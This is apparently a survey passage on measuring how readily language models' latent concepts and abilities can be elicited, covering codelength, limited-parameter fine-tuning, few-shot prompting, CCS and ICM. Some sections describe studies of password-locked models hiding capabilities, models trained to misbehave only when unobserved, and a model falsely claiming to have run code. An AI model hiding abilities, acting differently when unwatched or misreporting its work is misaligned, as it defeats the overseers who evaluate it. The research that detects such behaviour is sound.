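Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The ability was certainly present, so the experiment tested elicitation alone. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred demonstrations. The difference is smaller in bits than in examples. A choice among four options carries about two bits, so 300 answers carry about 600 bits, and one worked solution several hundred tokens long could easily carry as much. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance was lower no matter how many the model trained on.

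*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren et al., NeurIPS 2025) limits the number of trainable parameters instead of the number of labels. The experiments trained a small, randomly chosen subset of a model's weights and kept the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered, across several model families, sizes and types of task.

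A hundred parameters at 32 bits each hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, so training can't have stored a complex new skill in them. But "up to half" is the best case. The result also doesn't include the number of labels used in training, and finding good values for a hundred parameters may take many labels. The gap here is the one that training on correct labels closes, which is different from the gap in PGR.

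*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses EDL itself and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large fraction of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

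Donoway and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the toy models predict, EDL per token fell steadily with more data in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to almost zero. In the most convincing experiment, they taught a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the experiment changed what the model knew beforehand, it is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge and not just to task difficulty.

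They also measured how much information a small set of trainable parameters can absorb before it performs worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. With a million trainable parameters, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

Whether a skill is latent can depend on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct, an assistant model, on just 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out reasoning text improved. Codelength can therefore mislead, because the smaller models became better at predicting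 reasoning text without becoming better at reasoning. This resembles the format problem but is harder to remove.

All of these experiments compare abilities that a model has with abilities that it lacks. Salience is about differences among concepts that the model already has, and these differences could be much smaller. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour while updating only a random share of the trainable parameters, then divide the resulting score by the score from updating all of them. The division adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn even when all the trainable parameters can change.

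In one test, Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One version was sycophantic, and another left out obvious risks. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. When the researchers then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples of the behaviour, each model learned it more fully than its control did.

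They also compared three behaviours within Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the model reached 0.64 of its full fine-tuning score for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. It could learn all three with enough parameters, so the test seems to measure how readily the model adopts a behaviour. However, the low scores may partly reflect safety training against anger and drug advice, and the three behaviours could rank differently in a base model.

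The number of parameters needs tuning, because the model learns nothing with too few and everything with too many, and the differences only appear in between. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, 5% of the parameters were enough to bring out expressions of distress in one experiment, but another took 15 to 25%. Doing only some of the tasks on a list was a hard behaviour to bring out, even in the model trained to do it. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

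### What the counts depend on

Probe results depend heavily on the layer. In ELMo, part-of-speech tags took almost twice as many bits on the lowest layer as on the next one up. The best layer also varies with the concept, so using the same layer for everything could favor one concept over another. With online coding, a reasonable solution is to let Alice use the best layer for each concept and add the bits needed to name that layer to her message. In a model with 32 layers, naming one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is negligible compared with a surplus of 954 bits but not with one of 8.5.

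Regularization, the penalty on large weights, can matter even more. With 16 labels and activations that have thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, and without a penalty its weights keep growing and its probabilities approach 0 or 1. Suppose it gets 90% of new texts right but gives every answer 99.9% probability. Each wrong answer has a log loss of about 10 bits, so despite its 90% accuracy the probe averages about 1 bit per label, the same as giving both answers 50% probability.

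The penalty also favors concepts that change the activations a lot. If two classes lie ten times further apart along one direction than along another, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight to separate them along the first. Researchers often rescale each dimension of the activations before training, and this can change which of two concepts seems easier to learn.

The choice of optimizer and learning rate affects the total as well. Donoway and colleagues give the example of training the same regression twice, the second time with a learning rate ten times lower. Both runs can end at the same loss, but the slower one has a longer codelength because it predicts badly for longer. They recommend keeping the training procedure fixed in any comparison. This is sensible, but the comparison can still be unfair, since a learning rate can suit one concept better than another.

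Voita and Titov found codelength stable across probe sizes and random seeds, but their main comparison was between real and random tags, where the codelengths differed by a factor of almost two or more. Smaller differences may not hold when the settings change. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports online codelengths for phrase structure in versions of CoVe, an early set of pretrained word representations. Better versions generally had shorter codes, but the codelengths were indistinguishable over a wide range of language-modelling loss, from 1.9 to 2.5.

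Even a stable codelength would not show whether the model uses the concept, as BERT's mistake about the lawyer and the judge demonstrates. Fine-tuning tests use more directly, because the score depends on the model's own answers, but it can create a new connection between a representation and those answers. Restricting the number of labels or parameters limits how much training can add, which is the best reason to prefer a light fine-tune to a full one.

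All these counts need gold labels or good demonstrations for the concept. Researchers can use the counts to test the conjecture about weak labels on tasks where people know the answers. For a concept that people can't label reliably, researchers could only count labels on the easy cases and hope that the hard ones are similar.

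## Asking the model: zero-shot and few-shot accuracy

A base model can also apply a concept with no probe or fine-tuning, if a prompt describes the task in words. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a typical prompt contains a question and a proposed answer and ends with "I think this Claim is". The model then gives a probability to every token that could come next, and researchers compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Canavan and colleagues turn the comparison into a score:

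score = log P("True" | prompt) − log P("False" | prompt)

A positive score counts as the answer "True", even if neither "True" nor "False" is likely. If the model assigns "True" a probability of 2% and "False" a probability of 1%, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the answer is "True", although 97% of the probability is on other tokens.

A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt puts some labelled examples before the question, and a many-shot prompt includes as many as fit, which can be over a hundred.

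Zero-shot accuracy looks like the most direct measure of salience, because it seems that asking the model for a salient concept should be enough to elicit it. Researchers can compute this accuracy before any weak training, using labels only for scoring and without a probe that could learn the concept by itself. It is also close to the prior in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

### Why a bare prompt misleads

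Zero-shot accuracy may understate how salient a concept such as mathematical correctness is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports results for Llama 3.1 base models on three datasets. GSM8K tests whether a model can judge if solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca tests whether a model can pick the more helpful and harmless of two assistant replies. Zero-shot accuracy was 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. After fine-tuning on gold labels, the same models reached 78% on GSM8K and 92% on TruthfulQA.

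Fine-tuning on 2,560 gold labels might have taught the models something new. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the models examples with random labels, which carry no information about which answers are right. On Alpaca, one such example made Llama 3.1 70B significantly more accurate than it was with a zero-shot prompt, and brought it within a percentage point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. Four such examples added about 10 points to Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K and about 13 points to the 70B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. The models must already have been able to make these judgements, but the zero-shot prompt didn't elicit that ability.

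Correct labels still helped on GSM8K. With random labels, the 8B model's accuracy reached about 61% with four examples and did not rise further with more, while with correct labels it reached about 68% with sixteen.

Examples with random labels can also lower accuracy. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, the 70B model scored about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with many gold examples, but it did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than zero-shot. A plausible reason is that the zero-shot prompt already worked, so the random labels added only noise.

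### Recognizing a task and learning one

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had measured the effect of random labels before these experiments. It tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, prompting each model in two ways. With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing gold labels with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. Adding more than about eight examples helped little, whether the labels were gold or random.

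They then changed other parts of the examples to see what the models were using. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. With ordinary prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. So the examples helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

This suggested that correct labels hardly matter in a prompt, but most of the tests used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on 16 classification datasets with three model families, using models of up to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with gold labels rose as models grew and prompts got longer, while accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat.

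Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways that examples in a prompt can help a model. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it can already do. In task learning, the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels from the examples. Examples with random labels can help only through task recognition. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. Small models gained little from these examples, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 of them to match their accuracy with gold labels.

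In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found separate attention heads for recognition and learning. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 3% of heads most associated with recognition reduced the share of answers that were valid labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the heads most associated with learning reduced accuracy by about 30% but valid answers by only about 10%. Adding the output of the recognition heads to zero-shot prompts raised accuracy to few-shot levels, so the researchers attribute poor zero-shot performance mainly to weak recognition.

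That account may only partly explain the results on GSM8K. Comparing only the probabilities of "True" and "False" always gives a valid label, so a model can't lose points there by answering with another word. But it can still lose points if both words are so unlikely that the difference in their probabilities means little.

### A better measure: the gap between two curves

These results suggest splitting few-shot accuracy into parts:

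gold − chance = (zero-shot − chance) + (random − zero-shot) + (gold − random)

Here "gold" and "random" are the accuracies at which the two few-shot curves level off. The first term is the accuracy with the prompt alone. The second is the gain from showing the model the format, the possible answers and the kind of text. The third is the further gain from correct labels, which should be small for a salient concept because the model doesn't need labels to find it.

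On GSM8K, chance is 50%, and the 10-point gain from random labels puts zero-shot accuracy at about 51%. The equation becomes

18 ≈ 1 + 10 + 7

Random labels therefore produce about 11 of the 18 points (61%), and the bare prompt produces only one. On Alpaca, the third term is less than one point.

It is also useful to measure how many examples it takes for a curve to flatten. On Alpaca, one random label came close to the gold result, while on GSM8K the gold curve flattened after about 16 examples. Sixteen true-or-false labels carry at most 16 bits, so even the last seven points of accuracy required very little information from outside the model.

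By both measures, the Alpaca preference is more salient than mathematical correctness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Alpaca model was almost nine times larger. Pan and colleagues found that the gap tends to grow with model size, so the small gap on Alpaca is more impressive than the same gap would be in a smaller model. Still, a proper ranking would use the same model for both tasks.

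A small gap can also be misleading. If a model doesn't represent a concept and can't learn it from the prompt, both curves stay at chance and the gap is zero, so the measure only makes sense when the gold curve is clearly above chance. A low ceiling can also shrink the gap. On Alpaca, fine-tuning on ordinary human labels reached only 65.5%, which left less room for correct labels to improve accuracy. Few-shot accuracy can itself fall below the ceiling. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more than ten times as many gold labels added about 10 points on both Alpaca and GSM8K.

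Small gaps are hard to measure, too. With the 933 Alpaca test items in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an accuracy of around 65% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a measured gap of less than one point could easily be due to chance. Random labels add more noise. On average, four random true-or-false labels will all be correct in one prompt out of 16 and all wrong in another, so researchers need to average over many draws of the labels.

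### Wording and format

The prompts in the original experiments ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of the following word, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual in the training text unless a number comes next. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the most likely continuations of zero-shot prompts ending in a space were mostly numbers. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more. A trailing space can therefore change both the 18-point total and how it divides among the three terms.

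*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the position of this space on 15 models. Treating the space as part of the answer raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the MMLU exam from 61.5% to 63.9%. The largest effect on any model and dataset was about 11 points. Other prompt choices can matter more, as the same Llama model scored between 44.5% and 48.0% when the answer options came before the question.

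The separator between few-shot examples can also affect accuracy. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as separators in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. The best and worst differed by 18 to 29 points on MMLU for three assistant models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no more robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning.

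Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested assistant models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options on a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. This is reassuring about assistants but less so about base models, which are normally scored by comparing answer probabilities.

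A seven-point gap on GSM8K looks fragile compared with effects of this size. Using the same format for both curves reduces the problem, and repeating the comparison in several formats would show how much of it remains.

### Bias towards an answer

A model may also favor one answer word whatever the question. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of sorting reviews into "good" and "atrocious", where a model favors "good" because the word is more common.

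Such a bias can hide a concept completely. Suppose every true claim gets a score of −1 and every false claim a score of −3. The model then answers "False" every time and is right half the time, even though its scores separate the claims perfectly. Subtracting the average score, −2, changes the scores to +1 and −1 and raises accuracy to 100%. This kind of correction is called calibration.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) applied this calibration to 12 models, taking the average from about 100 examples with equal numbers of each answer. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, it raised the Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. The assistant version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. Nearly all of the initial gap between the two models was due to answer bias, which two solved examples in the prompt hadn't removed. Without calibration, a researcher might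 have concluded that assistant training had made reading comprehension far easier to elicit. Gains were smaller on other yes-or-no tasks and almost zero on four-option questions.

The correction has to match the dataset, model and prompt format. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused corrections from another dataset, they kept at least 80% of their benefit in 22% of cases. Corrections from another model or prompt format did so in 10% of cases. The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

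Choosing equal numbers of each answer requires gold labels. An older method, batch calibration, averages over unlabelled examples instead, and it gained 26.5 points on the same stories. However, it assumes that both answers are about equally common. Another option is to replace accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC.

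This affects how to interpret the 10-point gain from random labels on GSM8K. The examples might have helped the model recognize the task, or they might only have reduced a bias towards one answer by showing both. Computing AUROC for the zero-shot scores would help distinguish these explanations. If it were already high, that would mean the bare prompt had brought out the concept and only the cut-off was wrong.

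### Test items seen in pretraining

A model can also answer correctly because it remembers the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models few-shot prompts and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test set this way, while the other three models reproduced between 1% and 5%. ERNIE scored 91% on GSM8K, but only 17% when the reproduced items were counted as wrong. The lower figure is a harsh estimate, because the model might have solved many of those problems anyway.

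If a model had memorized the answers, the concept would look salient by every measure in this section. The model wouldn't need correct labels, so its accuracy with random labels would be high and close to its accuracy with correct ones.

Nobody outside Meta can check Llama's pretraining data directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* argues that contamination is unlikely to explain its results, partly because zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. This is weak evidence, since a prompt that fails to bring out an ability could also fail to bring out memorized text. A better argument is that the tasks had a new form. In the GSM8K experiments, the model judged whether a solution written by a language model was correct, whereas the original task is to write a solution.

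How often the model saw the test questions also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions and answers into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times in a controlled experiment. The gain in accuracy grew with repetition and faded as training continued, but was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times. A few copies of a test early in pretraining may therefore do little harm, but newly written test items are safer.

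### When the prompt names the concept

The last problem is harder to fix. A prompt normally names the concept, so its accuracy also depends on how clearly the wording identifies that concept. In the experiment with poems about the sun, the prompt asked only which poem was better. If it had asked which poem mentioned the sun, a large model would probably have scored close to 100%. The same concept would therefore look impossible to elicit or obvious, depending on the wording.

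Naming a concept in the prompt doesn't always get the model to classify by that concept, either. When Canavan and colleagues asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, zero-shot prompting was one of the methods that sorted them by political leaning instead. Similarly, zero-shot answers to a prompt about sexual explicitness in online comments matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels.

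Where the prompt names the concept also affects the result. Si and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-3 examples whose labels fitted either of two features, and tried to steer it towards one of them. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "positive" and "negative", increased the model's use of the intended feature by 12 to 16 points on average. An instruction describing the feature changed that use by less than 3 points and sometimes reduced it. For a version trained to follow instructions, the same instructions added 12 to 24 points. A low zero-shot score from a base model may therefore mean only that the model makes little use of instructions.

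The random-label curve has the same weakness. Random labels can't identify a concept, so accuracy with them depends on the words in the prompt and on what the model would guess from the texts. The arbitrary symbols that Pan and colleagues used avoid this problem. With no instruction and no meaningful label words, only the pairing of texts with symbols can identify the concept, and the number of examples needed shows how readily labels alone bring it out. In their tests, accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose faster with model size for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence implies another. Pan and colleagues attributed this to the second task being harder, so comparing concepts even with this measure requires tasks with similar maximum accuracy.

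## Recovering a concept with no labels at all

Label-free methods split a set of texts into two groups using only the model and the texts. If the split matches a concept, the match is very unlikely to be luck. A random labelling of 100 texts would agree with the gold labels on 90 or more of them less than once in 10^16 tries. A match would therefore be strong evidence that the concept is salient, because the method could have produced a huge number of other splits and nobody steered it away from them. The main reservation is that most of these methods still use a prompt, which may name the concept.

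### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). A statement and its negation can't both be true, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that assigns them opposite values. Few properties of a text other than truth should behave this way.

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
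2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true, and this normalization is meant to remove the difference due to the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻, choosing its weights to minimize the average of

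loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two of 0.9, which would label both texts true, give a loss of 1.45.

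The loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true", since a consistent probe that gets every answer backwards scores as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the accuracy of the better one. This choice uses one bit of information from the gold labels. That hardly matters when accuracy is high, but it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

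CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. A misleading prompt that put wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, partly because CCS could sometimes find it from a single contrast pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets. They also tried a method that ignores the loss. It subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than CCS. The result suggests that truth is prominent in these datasets, but also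 that the logic of negation contributes little and that CCS might find whatever varies most between the two texts in a pair.

### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking a property other than truth. This can be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities then add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, which is its minimum. A second theorem shows that any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any way, without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

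The theorems only show that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them. To sort questions by their number of letters, the probe would have to give opposite answers to the two texts in a pair, so the activations would have to represent a combination of the letter count and the final "Yes" or "No", which most models probably don't do. The probe CCS finds therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations. This is a problem for lie detection, but it is roughly what we want from a measure of salience.

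Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method all sorted the reviews well by sentiment before the words were added, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% afterward. PCA and clustering sorted by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

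Nobody expects real data to contain such an odd feature, so Farquhar and colleagues next added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. All the methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This could happen because each pair ends once in "positive" and once in "negative", and exactly one of those words matches Alice's opinion, so agreement with Alice satisfies the same logic as truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether the same word occurs twice, rather than tracking anyone's beliefs.

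In a subtler version, the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the text being classified. Instead, it showed her naming the topics of several other texts and getting the answer wrong whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then repeated her error on new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

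Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are also consistent under negation. Requiring consistency with more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily distinguish those beliefs from the truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this. It observes that normalization removes only the most salient difference within a pair, the last word, and that the next most salient may not be truth. It therefore sorts the pairs into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. This helps only when the clusters form around the unwanted feature. If all the reviews that Alice likes formed one cluster, every text ending in "positive" in that cluster would agree with her, and subtracting the cluster's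 average would remove the agreement. But if the clusters formed around sentiment, the same subtraction would remove sentiment.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, uses the model's predictions in place of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives every possible labelling of a dataset a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies

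Mutual predictability is the sum, over all labelled texts, of

log P(label of this text | this text, all the other texts with their labels)

To compute one term, the method puts the other labelled texts in a prompt as examples and measures the probability the base model assigns to the remaining label. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern the model can learn from examples. This rules out the letter-counting probe, which satisfies the logic of negation, because a model would have difficulty predicting its labels. It doesn't rule out "Banana" and "Shed", because a model could predict those labels almost perfectly.

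Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that break a simple rule. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. These rules exclude some empty solutions, such as labelling everything "True", which is very predictable.

The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction reduces the score by two points. Dropping the probability of a single label from 90% to 86% reduces it slightly more. The penalty is therefore weak, and the search needs a separate step to repair contradictions.

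There are far too many labellings to score them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose about eight texts, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another text, with a strong preference for unlabelled texts that have a logical connection to labelled ones. The search can also return to a text it has already labelled.
3. Give this text the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels.
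4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two texts involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set of labels if its score is higher than before. If the score fell by d, accept with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines as the search goes on.

The search then returns to step 2. Occasionally accepting a worse score helps it escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. On average, the search took between two and four steps per text. Afterwards, the researchers used the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them.

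Starting with eight labels was a compromise between labelling nothing and labelling the whole dataset. With no labels, the model had too little context to infer the task and did little better than chance. Starting with random labels or zero-shot predictions for every example often left the search stuck in a bad labelling.

### A trace on four statements

The ICM paper illustrates its score with four statements:

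- A: lying is more harmless than honesty
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying
- C: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

A and B must have opposite labels, and so must C and D. The paper gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented. The score uses α = 50.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictory pairs | Score |
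|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 95% | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 80% | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 60% | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 90% | 2 | −25.1 |

The correct labelling scores highest. The labelling in the second row is its exact reverse and is equally consistent logically. It scores lower only because the statements contain the word "harmless" and the model has learned something about what that word means. Labelling everything "True" comes second despite its contradictions, and would come first, with a score of −6.0, if the model gave each of those labels a probability of 99%.

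Suppose the search starts with two random labels, "True" for A, which is wrong, and "True" for D, which is right. The labels don't contradict each other, but if the model gives them probabilities of only 20% and 50%, the score is −115.1. The search next picks B because it is logically connected to A. B is easy to judge, and the model finds "True" more probable for it, which contradicts the label for A. The repair step compares the two consistent options, and changing A to "False" fits better with the label for D. With all three labels at 90%, the score rises to −15.8 and the search accepts the change. C then gets the label "False", all four labels rise to 95%, and the score reaches −10.3.

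### Results

The benchmark tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks.

| Task | ICM | Training on outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | not reported |

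The CCS figures are for the best layer, which a researcher without labels couldn't have chosen.

The most striking case is guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM, which recovered the concept almost fully from the model. The annotators' labels for the training examples were only 53.8% accurate, so the model could learn little from them.

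The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also randomly corrupted gold labels until these were exactly as accurate as ICM's labels. ICM's labels worked substantially better in a prompt than the corrupted ones, probably because ICM's mistakes are ones the model itself would make. Such mistakes fit the pattern the model has inferred, while random mistakes make any pattern harder to detect.

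The method is fairly robust to wrong starting labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, making all of them wrong lowered accuracy moderately. Without the consistency rules, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every text the same label, while results on TruthfulQA were only slightly worse.

The researchers expected ICM to fail on the preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. The prompt didn't mention the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's blog, lists this failure as one of two main limitations. The other is that inputs must be short, because many have to fit in one prompt. For the Claude assistant, the researchers avoided this limit by splitting the data into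 parts and relabelling each part with a model fine-tuned on the others.

### How much of this needs ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. One was bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own predictions as examples. They asked the model for zero-shot predictions on some texts, put eight of those in a prompt to label more texts, and used the new predictions in longer prompts. The other was enforcing consistency. If a mathematics problem had several proposed solutions, they marked the highest-scoring one as true, along with any others that gave the same answer, and marked the rest as false. If no solution had a positive score, they marked them all as false.

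Combining the two closed 83 to 100% of the gap between zero-shot and many-shot prompting with gold labels. With fine-tuning, it closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. Random labels in the prompt had already closed a good part of both gaps. On Alpaca and GSM8K, even fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency came close to the gold result. Starting with the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after more rounds.

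This conflicts less than it seems to with the ICM paper, which describes mutual predictability as the main reason for the method's success. Bootstrapping chooses each label by conditioning on other labels, so it tends to raise mutual predictability without computing it. The follow-up does show that these benchmarks don't require a careful search for the best score. That is mostly useful for measuring salience, since a concept that several crude methods recover is presumably easier to bring out than one that needs a careful search.

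Training set size also matters. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about two thousand examples to about thirty thousand, gold labels gave a ten-point gain that the label-free methods mostly didn't match, and some of those methods fell to between 50 and 55%. They didn't test ICM at this size. They attribute this gap to large gold datasets teaching the model something new, which no label-free method can do. The claim of matching gold labels therefore applies to small datasets, where gold labels do little more than elicit what the model already knows.

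They had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 texts. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would be cheating, because finding it requires gold labels. ICM also takes a lot of computation. Each step requires a prediction for every text labelled so far, so the total number of predictions grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 texts with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

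The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem. The paper describes its rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule it actually used required answers to a question to share a label exactly when their gold labels agreed. Suppose the question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The gold labels mark all four as wrong, so the method must label them all true or all false. If the model knows that London is a capital, the method can then label Saint Petersburg correctly even if the model knows nothing about that city. The 90.9% was therefore not obtained entirely without labels, and nobody has worked out how much of it depends on them.

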